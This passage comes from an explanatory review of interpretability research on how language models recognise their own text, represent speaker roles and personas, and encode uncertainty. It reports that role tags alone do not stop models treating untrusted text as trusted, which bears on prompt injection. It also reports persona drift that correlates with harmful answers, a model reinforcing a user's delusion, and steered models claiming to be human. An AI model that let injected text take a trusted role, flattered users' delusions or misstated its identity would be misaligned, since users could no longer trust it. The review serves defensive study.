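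Asvin G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, to find out when the effect appears. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the other. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones.

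| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After SFT | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy than on other models' text |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

The base model in this experiment read text it had generated itself, so its lack of a gap is better evidence than the earlier result for base Llama.

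The SFT result is the most informative because the direction of the gap depends on the role tags. The same answers produced relatively low entropy in the assistant's turn but relatively high entropy elsewhere. After SFT, the relatively low entropy on the model's own writing seems to depend on a sign that the Assistant is speaking, but after DPO it no longer does.

SFT and DPO were enough to make a model respond differently to its own outputs, although both are off-policy methods, meaning that they train on existing answers rather than on feedback from the model's own outputs. The researchers suggest that the effect may depend on how developers select the training data, or on the practice of training only on the assistant's turns.

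The gap could have grown over training partly because OLMo's answers became more predictable to any reader. Each checkpoint read its own newly generated answers, while the comparison texts stayed the same, so more predictable answers would widen the gap even if the model had become no better at picking up its own style. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite earlier work in which clipping, a limit on the size of updates in common reinforcement-learning algorithms, lowered entropy even when the rewards were random. Separating the two explanations would require the checkpoints to read one another's answers, as the five models did.

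### The effect under different personas

The gap also appears when models play characters other than the default Assistant. The researchers repeated the reciprocal experiment with all five models playing a pirate, and then with all five playing a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. For instance, Llama playing a pirate continued its own answers more confidently than those of Qwen playing a pirate.

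They then used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, having it write under eight personas and read each text under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the writer's and reader's personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant. The base version of Llama showed a much weaker form of this pattern.

Asvin G. and Lindsey rank changes of persona and model by how much they raise the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy rises a little when the writer and reader share a persona other than the Assistant, and more when their personas differ. It always rises when the text comes from a different model, by an amount that depends on the two models. They propose that entropy is lower for text that the model assigns a higher probability and for text that is more familiar from training. Familiarity would explain why entropy is lowest when the Assistant reads its own text, because post-training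 consists largely of the Assistant's answers.

However, the kind of text could also explain the Assistant's lower value. A pirate's answers may vary more than a plain explanation of how vaccines work, which would make them harder to predict even for a model playing the pirate. Comparing a matched pair of pirates with a matched pair of Assistants changes both the persona and the kind of text.

### How surprise affects the next prediction

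It might seem obvious that a model is more certain when it reads its own text. For surprise, something close to this follows from the mathematics. If a writer samples tokens with probabilities p, a reader with probabilities q has an average surprise of

−Σ p ln q,

which is smallest when q equals p. No other model can therefore find a text less surprising, on average, than the model that sampled it in the same context. But this rule doesn't apply to entropy. A reader that gives a probability of 0.98 to the wrong token has very low entropy and will be very surprised. A link between authorship and entropy needs a further step, in which the surprise of past tokens affects the spread of later predictions.

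Asvin G. and Lindsey first looked for this step in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B by having it continue passages of web text at several sampling temperatures. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, entropy stayed roughly flat. At lower temperatures, which favor likely tokens, entropy fell as the text went on, and at a high temperature it rose. The base model therefore already becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens.

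A second experiment measured how a single token affects the entropy of the model's next prediction. The researchers recorded the entropy H after a fixed context, appended one token with surprise S, and recorded the new entropy H′. In each context, they tested tokens at 20 ranks, from the most likely to much less likely ones. In one chat context, for example, the most likely token was "were", and they also tried "lived" and the less expected "built". Since the rest of the context stayed the same, any difference in H′ came from the appended token.

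They fitted the results with a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, (S − H) / H is the relative excess surprise, which is zero when a token's surprise S equals H, the average surprise under the model's prediction. The sensitivity a measures how strongly excess surprise affects the next entropy, and the intercept β is the relative change in entropy after a token with no excess surprise.

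The example from the first section illustrates the formula. The model is about to answer "What about 9 / 2?" and its entropy is 0.80 nats. For illustration, a is 0.2, and β is 0 for ordinary text and −0.3 for chat. If the next token is "It", with a surprise of 1.61 nats, the relative excess surprise is (1.61 − 0.80) / 0.80, or 1.01. In ordinary text, entropy rises by 20% to 0.96 nats. In chat, the negative intercept β outweighs this rise, and entropy falls by 10% to 0.72 nats.

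| Next token | Relative excess surprise | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9" | −0.55 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| "It" | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| "That" | 1.88 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Average when the model samples | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The last row explains why the base model's entropy stayed flat at temperature 1. A model's own sampled tokens have no excess surprise on average, so with a β of zero there is no drift. The writer from the first section who preferred "That" to "9" would cause an average surprise of 1.97 nats. The formula gives an average next entropy of 1.03 nats in ordinary text after that writer's choices, instead of 0.80. A difference like this, repeated over many tokens, could produce the gap between a model's own text and someone else's.

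The researchers fitted the line in three conditions: the post-trained Llama at the start of its answers to 20 chat prompts, the same model on 50 passages of web text, and the base model on the same passages. The sensitivity was similar in all three, but the intercept was close to zero for both models on web text and strongly negative in chat. So at the start of a chat answer, entropy drops even after a token that is no more or less surprising than expected.

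### Steering surprise and steering entropy

The fitted line describes how the model's predictions change, but not what inside the model causes the change. To look for an internal signal, Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's activations by how surprising the incoming token was and averaged each group. At layer 21 of 80, the averages lay along a smooth curve in order of surprise. They found similar curves for other quantities, including the entropy of the upcoming prediction and running averages of entropy.

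The curves for text the model wrote itself ran in different directions from those for other text. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When the base and post-trained models read the same web text, the similarity at layer 21 was between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. When the post-trained model's activations came from its own chat answers, the similarity to the base model was slightly negative for every quantity.

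Chat formatting could explain this, so the researchers ran a control in which the post-trained model read conversations in the same format and only the assistant's answers changed. These came from either Llama itself or Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions remained almost unrelated, which suggests that Llama encodes surprise and entropy differently when it reads its own text. But the Qwen model is far smaller, and its answers may differ from Llama's in quality and predictability as well as authorship. Answers from another 70B model would make a better control.

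To test whether the surprise representation affects the model's predictions, the researchers steered the model towards each surprise bin by adding half the difference between the bin's average and the overall average across layers 0 to 39. Steering towards high surprise raised output entropy and steering towards low surprise lowered it, by roughly as much as the bins' surprise values. The text stayed the same, so the change in entropy came from changing the surprise representation.

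Steering along the equally readable representation of entropy had almost no effect. Moving from the lowest entropy bin (0 nats) to the highest (0.93) changed output entropy by 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. If the representation controlled the output, the change should have been about 0.93 nats. The model seems to represent its uncertainty here, but the representation has little influence on the uncertainty itself.

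The two steering tests used different settings, which makes their results harder to compare. The entropy test steered only layers 4 to 20, though it used 1.5 times the difference between averages instead of 0.5 times. Steering entropy over the same 40 layers as the other test might have had more effect.

Other entropy-related directions do influence the same model. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* steered Llama along a direction for the entropy of an upcoming prediction, which changed how readily the model claimed to have written a text. About 90% of the effect came from a component that tracks a running average of entropy over the preceding text. Llama may therefore use its recent uncertainty when it judges a text, even if the representation of its current uncertainty barely affects its next prediction.

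### Recognition or just probable text

These changes could happen without the model identifying itself as the author. Post-training teaches a model to write in a certain way, so it assigns high probability to its own answers. Reading probable tokens, in turn, leads to low entropy in its predictions. On this simpler account, the model responds to how probable a text is, and a good imitation of its writing would have the same effect.

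A small experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* illustrates how quickly a model's predictions adapt to the text it reads. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, answering a question about looking at the stars in each role. It then read each answer under either the original prompt or a generic one, "You are a helpful assistant". In the first 20 tokens, its average surprisal was two to three times as high under the generic prompt. By token 80, the difference had shrunk, which is consistent with the model picking up the character's voice from the answer itself.

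The simpler account can also explain most of the persona results. A prompt to play a pirate makes pirate talk more probable, but each model plays a pirate in its own way, so it assigns the highest probability to its own version. This can also explain the advantage of matched personas within Llama. Familiarity from training may add to the effect for the Assistant, but familiar text is usually also probable, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

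The negative intercept in chat is harder to explain by surprise alone, because entropy falls even when the incoming token is exactly as surprising as expected. Something about the chat context must also lower entropy. But the intercept is weak evidence that the model recognises its own text, because Asvin G. and Lindsey measured it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer, and chose the appended token themselves. The effect is better described as a response to entering the Assistant's role.

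The large difference in intercepts could also come partly from comparing the opening of an answer with ordinary running text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that post-training concentrates probability especially early in an answer, and the web passages had no comparable starting point. The intercept probably doesn't stay that negative throughout an answer. At the illustrative value of −0.3, ten tokens that were each as surprising as expected would reduce an entropy of 0.80 nats to about 0.02, leaving the model with almost no uncertainty about later words.

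Results from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo-3 show that the simpler account must at least include the speaker's role. The same words had opposite effects on the gap depending on where they appeared, so "probable" has to mean probable for the speaker that the tags indicate. Even this doesn't fully explain why the model had higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text when both appeared outside the assistant's turn.

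A more direct test would compare a model's entropy when it reads its own answer and when it reads another model's answer, using answers that are equally surprising to the model at each step. Any difference in entropy would then have to come from something other than surprise. The experiments of Asvin G. and Lindsey don't include this comparison. They do show that large post-trained models respond to their own text in a way that other models don't, and that an internal signal of surprise can cause part of that response, but they don't yet establish a separate representation of authorship.

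### What the researchers leave unexplained

Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how a model computes whether it is on-policy, or how it encodes the result. It might recognise features of its style or the character of its default persona, or it might compare the text with an earlier plan for the answer. They suspect that models combine several of these methods. They also don't know how the surprise signal changes output entropy, or what else contributes. A later section covers the possible comparison with an earlier plan, and evidence that explicit reports of a prefill use a different mechanism from the effect on entropy.

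The researchers tentatively explain how the effect emerges in training. Post-training could first make the model more confident in the Assistant's turns. Its own answers would then contain more unsurprising tokens, which would lower entropy further through the link already present in the base model, and the cycle would repeat. This would explain why off-policy training is sufficient. The researchers leave open whether models that learn mainly from their own outputs develop a different kind of recognition.

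The prompts were also simple questions, and the models were much weaker than the best available at the time. Modern agents work with long contexts in which their own messages alternate with documents, file contents and tool outputs. These experiments don't show whether a model's entropy would rise and fall with each change of author in such a context, or whether the mix of text would obscure the effect.

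## Reading role and persona from activations

When a chat model plays a pirate, its character changes, but its words still carry the assistant's role tag. A model's activations might therefore encode who is speaking in each stretch of text separately from which character the model is playing. Researchers have studied these with different methods, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

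### Training a probe on role tags alone

In ordinary conversations, text in user tags usually sounds like a question or request, and text in reasoning tags sounds like someone thinking aloud. A probe trained on such conversations could therefore score well by learning the wording and ignoring the tags.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this by training their probes on text that belongs to no role. They wrapped each of 250 passages of web text separately in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output tags, which made 1,250 sequences per model. Because the same passages appear under every tag, their wording can't help the probe predict the role. The researchers also left out the activations of the tag tokens and added filler text where necessary to keep a passage's position in the sequence from revealing its role. The probe can therefore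 use only the tag's effect on the activations of the words inside it.

Each layer has a linear probe that gives every token a probability for each role. A token's reasoning score is its probability for the reasoning role, and the other scores work the same way.

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. The probes had not been trained on any conversations. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role, at the model's middle layer.

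| Text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With correct tags, the probes separated the roles well, giving the user's and assistant's words average reasoning scores of only 3% and 5%. Removing the tags barely changed the results. Even when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

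### Wording against tags in four models

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations. The users' messages came from two public collections, and each model wrote its own answers. The researchers compared correctly tagged conversations with versions wrapped entirely in tool tags. If tags determined the scores, the tool-tag columns below would be close to zero.

| Model | User's messages, user tags | User's messages, tool tags | Assistant's answers, assistant tags | Assistant's answers, tool tags |
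|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The wording mattered more than the tag in every model and across layers. Tool tags still raised the tool score of the users' messages, from at most about 5% with the correct tags to between 9% and 20%.

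Position was the main cue for system text. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens into the sequence. Untagged text at the very start scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. Developers normally put system prompts first, so a model could learn to associate an early position with system text. The researchers tested this in only one model, and they note that developers train models on system prompts in very different ways.

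These results mean that developers can't rely on tags alone to stop a model from treating untrusted text as if it came from a trusted role.

### Does the model keep a separate record of the tag?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate representations for text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning. A footnote limits this to "overlapping linear projections", a much weaker claim. The experiments show that the probe's direction responds to both tags and wording, but another direction could still respond to the tag alone.

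An invented example shows how a probe could fail to isolate a model's representation of role tags. Suppose two numbers in the model's activations carry information about role. Let T be 1 for reasoning tags, −1 for user tags and 0 for no tags. Let W be 1 for wording that sounds like reasoning and 0 for neutral web text. The first number equals T, and the second equals T + 4W. On neutral web text, both numbers equal T, so the training data can't distinguish them. If a probe trained on that text gives them equal weights of 1, its score is 2T + 4W.

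| Text | First number | Second number | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text in reasoning tags | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reasoning in reasoning tags | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Reasoning without tags | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning in user tags | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The probe classifies reasoning in user tags as reasoning, as strongly as it does web text in reasoning tags, even though the first number records the tag perfectly. A probe trained on several kinds of wording under every tag could find that number, but Ye and colleagues trained theirs only on web text.

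Percentages can also make the effect of a tag look smaller than it is. In gpt-oss-20b, the average user score of users' messages fell from 99.7% to 87.6% under tool tags. If we treat these averages as single probabilities, the odds fell from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The tag tokens also remain in the sequence, so later tokens can attend to them regardless of what the activations at the words contain.

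Li and colleagues provide evidence that some models do keep such information and use it. They placed the same neutral description, about 50 to 65 tokens long, in an Assistant, User or System message. In 13 of 25 open models, the Assistant's version stood apart from the other two. The measure was the ratio

R = D(User, System) / average of D(Assistant, User) and D(Assistant, System),

where D is the distance between the activations for two versions of the text. A low R means that the two outside roles look alike and the Assistant's looks different. The researchers computed the same ratio for the other two roles and counted a layer only if the Assistant's was the lowest for at least 80% of the texts. Both gpt-oss models that Ye and colleagues probed are among the 13.

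Li and colleagues then edited the activations at each layer by finding the eight directions along which the Assistant's and User's versions differed most and exchanging the values along them. When asked who wrote the message, the unedited gpt-oss-20b answered "you" for 77% of Assistant messages and no User messages. Giving an Assistant message the User's values removed almost all of these answers. The reverse edit made the model claim to have written User messages, closing 60% of the gap. After the edits, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

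In the gpt-oss and Qwen3.8 models, these edits worked mainly at the tokens that close the message. Ye and colleagues excluded those tokens from their probes, so the probes may have missed where these models read the role.

The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues used neutral wording, so their results don't show what happens when the wording suggests a different role from the tag. Researchers could test this case by combining the methods, putting text that sounds like reasoning in user tags and then probing and editing the closing tokens. The evidence so far supports the claim that wording strongly affects a direction that tags also affect, but not the claim that the model has no separate record of the tag.

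The record can also depend on small details of the format. Qwen3.8-27B's chat template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier Assistant messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block and the model answered without reasoning, the probability that it claimed such a message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10. In gpt-oss-20b, hiding the two extra tokens its template adds reduced the probability only from 0.77 to 0.61.

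### From single traits to whole characters

Research on characters began with single traits. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They derived each vector from a description of the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, adding a persona vector brings out the trait, and training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can strengthen or weaken it.

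Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this approach to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. The researchers discarded answers that another language model judged to be out of character, then averaged the activations over the words of the remaining answers to get a vector for each character.

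They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan lay towards one end, and an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant towards the other.

This result depends partly on the list of characters, since a list with many ghosts and consultants is likely to produce that contrast as its main direction. The position of the default Assistant is more informative, because the researchers added it only after finding the directions. The Assistant was extreme on the main direction but fairly ordinary on the next nine. On a scale from 0 to 1 covering all the characters, it lay 0.03 from one end of the main direction and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of each of the others.

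For their other experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction, the Assistant Axis:

axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average over the role-playing characters.

The axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 to the main direction at the middle layer of each model. The Assistant is at one end of the axis because the formula defines it that way. A similar issue complicates the idea that models judge authorship by comparison with the Assistant, since researchers chose that reference point too.

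*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a scale, without claiming it is the unique direction for the Assistant. The study broke a model's activations into many simpler features, steered them one at a time, and found several that moved the model between the Assistant and role-play. The paper suggests that this switch relies partly on the same mechanisms as switching between the Assistant and an ordinary story. If so, the axis may summarise several mechanisms.

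### When models drift away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues used the axis to follow the three models through conversations of up to 15 turns. Other language models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant's usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The lowest positions came with user messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, disclosed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice.

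The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, so the word "drift" is somewhat misleading in suggesting a gradual slide. The message's content explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer moved from the previous one. Models could also return to the Assistant's range after leaving it. In one conversation, Qwen began in character as a criminal information broker, and a series of requests for practical explanations brought it back.

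The finding about code may not hold for longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations after long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted substantially, especially in their tone and how they described themselves. Compacting the earlier conversation didn't reliably reset them. The study scored the models' behaviour, so it doesn't show whether their activations moved along an axis like Lu and colleagues'.

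In all three models, distance from the Assistant was moderately correlated with harmful answers to a later question (0.39 to 0.52). But a model can be far from the Assistant without being harmful. An angel and a demon were about equally far from it, and models that had played the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures distance from the Assistant, so other directions must distinguish the characters a model might play instead.

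### Steering along the axis and limiting movement

Lu and colleagues also steered the models along the axis. They gave each model a role close to the Assistant's, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen playing a debugger identified itself as Qwen, a large language model. After some steering away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered the same way, Gemma tended to invent a nonhuman identity and rarely claimed to be human, while Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

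Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character. They often still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

Constant steering also changes answers that were already normal. To avoid this, the researchers developed activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activations h with

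h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 2. If the model's position is 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If its position is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5 times v and moves the model back to 2.

Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings by comparing many options on the same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. They also replayed a few worrying conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they were uncovering a new kind of mind. With capping, it answered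 more cautiously and didn't reinforce the belief.

### The Assistant as one character among many

These results support an older idea, often called the simulator view. Writers including Jacob Andreas, the pseudonymous janus and Murray Shanahan have described a language model as something like an author that can produce many characters. On this view, traits and goals belong to a character, not necessarily to the network that produces it. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues applies this idea to post-training. On their account, a model trained on an answer becomes more like the sort of character who would give it.

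If post-training selects and refines an existing character, the base model should already contain something like the Assistant. Lu and colleagues tested this by taking the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and steering the base versions along it while they continued openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose.

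Marks and colleagues take this as direct evidence that post-training selects a region from an existing range of characters. The experiment does show that the direction already had a related meaning in the base models, but the characters it brought out there were mainly helpful humans. Lu and colleagues think that other associations, such as being an AI, came later. Post-training therefore seems to have added to an existing type of character.

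The evidence may also overrepresent features that models learn before post-training. Marks and colleagues point out that these may be easier to interpret than features learned from scratch during post-training. Researchers would then mostly find the earlier features, even if the later ones were just as important.

The Assistant may not account for everything a chat model does. Marks and colleagues contrast two possibilities. The network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only to serve them, or it might run the character much as an operating system runs a program, with no aims beyond simulating it well. They are unsure how complete their account is. The Assistant Axis locates a character but doesn't show whether anything else influences the model's behaviour, so it can't settle the question.

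### How the findings fare on the three tests

The role probes pass the reading test, but they pick up a mixture of tag, wording and position. They haven't passed the intervention test, because Ye and colleagues changed the text and its tags without editing the activations directly. The closest evidence is that when system and user instructions conflicted, the ratio of system to user scores predicted which one gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. The probes do poorly on the outside-reader test, because anyone can see that a passage sounds like reasoning, and the probes treat the assistant's role as one label among five.

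The results of Li and colleagues are stronger, though they apply to only some models. The Assistant's message can be distinguished from both outside roles, as the outside-reader test requires for role, and editing the activations changes the model's claims about authorship. The edits can also affect behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. In a guessing game, a message said its writer had chosen a secret number. The model had to reply "Go ahead" if the message was the Assistant's and guess if it was the user's. Giving an Assistant message the User's activation values made gpt-oss-120b switch roles in every game, and gpt-oss-20b in about half under one version of the rules. It had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, although the reverse edit had a small effect there. Twelve of the 25 models fail even the reading test by this measure.

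Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis pass the reading and intervention tests, since steering with them changes traits, claimed identities and harmful answers as predicted. They do less well on the outside-reader test. Marks and colleagues report that models represent the Assistant's traits with the same features they use for other characters' traits. A sycophancy feature may therefore be active both when a model flatters someone and when it reads about a flatterer.

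The Assistant Axis has a similar problem, because Lu and colleagues averaged activations over the characters' own words. When the base version of Gemma was given the answers that the chat version had written, it produced almost the same main directions, although it hadn't played any of the characters. These directions may therefore largely reflect the style of the text. A better test would give the model different character prompts followed by the same neutral answer, and check whether the character could still be identified from the activations.

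## Reading uncertainty from activations

A probe for role can score well by detecting the wording of a text instead of its tags. Probes for uncertainty have a similar problem, because several quantities tend to change together. On hard questions, a model usually spreads its predictions more widely, gets more answers wrong and states less confidence. A probe trained to detect one of these may be detecting another.

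### Four quantities that usually move together

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model has learned the common mistake that it is Sydney rather than Canberra. The numbers below are invented.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction for the city's name | 0.20 nats (0.95 for "Sydney", 0.05 for "Canberra") |
| Chance that the model's answer is correct | 5% |
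| Verbal confidence (what the model states when asked) | 90% |
| Difficulty of the question | Low, since nine out of ten other models get it right |

Probes for entropy, verbal confidence and difficulty would all suggest that the answer is correct. Only a probe for correctness could detect the error, and only if the model's activations contained information that "Sydney" was wrong. On most questions the four quantities agree, so a good score on an ordinary test is weak evidence about which of them a probe has found.

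### Predicting whether a model will answer correctly

This line of research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which trained classifiers to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu et al., 2025) applied the method to eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 32 times. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers to each question from the last layer's activations at the end of the question.

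The activations at the end of the question are the same for all 32 answers, because the model hasn't started answering. The probe can therefore learn only how hard the question is for this model, not which of its answers are good. It may capture only how hard the question is for models in general. Ashuach and colleagues' comparison, described in the first section, found that a model's own activations gave only a modest advantage on facts and none in mathematics.

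Teplica and colleagues wanted to know whether a model works out its uncertainty separately or whether the uncertainty comes from the process of answering. They used causal tracing, a form of patching. For a question about the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, they first ran the model normally (the clean run). They then replaced the name's input vectors with zeros (the corrupted run), and finally repeated the corrupted run while restoring the clean activations at one location. If the same parts of the network produce the answer and the uncertainty, each restoration should bring both back by the same proportion:

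(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted),

where m is the probability of the correct answer's first token and p is the probe's output. Suppose that zeroing the name lowers m from 0.8 to 0.1 and p from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring one layer brings p halfway back, to 0.6, then m should return to 0.45.

In these tests, and in others that switched off whole attention and feed-forward layers, accuracy and the probe's output mostly responded to the same interventions. The researchers conclude that, at least for recalling facts, the probe reads uncertainty from the question-answering process itself. Questions that contained their own answer were a regular exception. For the question of who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer even less likely than in the corrupted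 run.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The tracing experiment left out questions that the model got confidently wrong, where confidence and accuracy differ. Zeroing a name also removes any sign of how obscure the person is, so a probe that only recognised obscure names would respond in much the same way.

### Comparing answers to the same question

One way to rule out difficulty is to compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Confidence Manifold* with TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave each question, followed by an answer from the dataset, to 11 models ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-14B. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe's AUROC on new questions ranged from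 0.80 for GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. A probe that used only the answer's length scored 0.54.

A much simpler rule did almost as well. It averages the activations for correct answers and for incorrect ones, within a small subspace of two to eight dimensions, and checks which average a new answer is closer to:

confidence = exp(−d_c) / (exp(−d_c) + exp(−d_i)),

where d_c and d_i are the distances to the correct and incorrect averages. An answer at distances 2 and 3 would get 0.73. Since this rule came within 0.02 of the trained probe, correct and incorrect answers seem to differ mainly by a shift in one direction.

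The probes clearly outperformed the models' own outputs on TruthfulQA. One output measure, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. It scored between 0.44 and 0.64 in the four models compared, and entropy did no better. But on three more ordinary datasets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, about the same as the distance-based rule. Cho and colleagues explain that a model's output probabilities reflect its beliefs, which are often wrong on TruthfulQA.

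This doesn't explain how the activations could contain a truth that the model's answers don't reflect. The model may have the right information but repeat the misconception because people often do. Or the probe, which was trained on labelled examples, may have learned to recognize how popular misconceptions sound. The same-question comparison doesn't rule this out, because only one answer in each pair might sound like a popular misconception.

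The researchers also steered the models along the probe's direction while the models generated their own answers to TruthfulQA questions. Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 56% of the questions wrongly without steering, 61% at one end of the steering range and 52% at the other. Steering along random directions changed this share by 0.8 percentage points, and steering along directions orthogonal to the probe's changed it by 0.3. Five other models gave similar results. The experiment measured which answers the models gave, not how sure they were, so with these controls the direction passes the intervention test for truth but not for uncertainty. However, a direction for avoiding folklore would also have reduced errors on these questions.

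The dataset supplied the answers for the probes, so the high scores don't show that a model can tell when its own answer is wrong. A better experiment would have a model answer each question many times, keep the questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and train a probe on activations at the end of each answer. This would hold question difficulty constant and use only the model's own answers.

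### Correctness and stated confidence

A model might have information about its accuracy and still state a confidence that doesn't match. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the two signals separately in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In one prompt, they asked the model only to solve a problem, and they used a probe to predict how often it would be right over 50 attempts. In another, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 without solving the problem, and they used a second probe to predict the rating. In the base version of Qwen, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

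The two probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Two probes can use different directions even when the properties they predict are related, so the researchers also compared sets of ten directions for each property. The sets for the two properties were about as far apart as random sets of the same size.

However, the separation depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy, the two directions were partly aligned under the prompt that asked only for a rating, with a similarity of 0.26 at layer 21. Under a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The researchers call this reasoning contamination and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But that prompt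 asked for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem was apparently enough to reverse the relationship.

Only the signal for stated confidence has a good control for question difficulty. To find a steering vector for it, the researchers asked every question under 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. Within each question, they subtracted the activations for low confidence ratings from those for high ones, so the vector can't reflect difficulty, though it may partly reflect the instruction to sound confident. The accuracy probe compares different questions, so it may well reflect their difficulty.

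For each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, Miao and Ungar used one probe to estimate the model's expected accuracy from its activations, then steered its stated confidence to match. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. They describe overconfidence as a failure to read out information already in the model. The result shows that the information was available, but not that the model could have used it unaided, because the correction relied on an outside probe trained on labelled answers.

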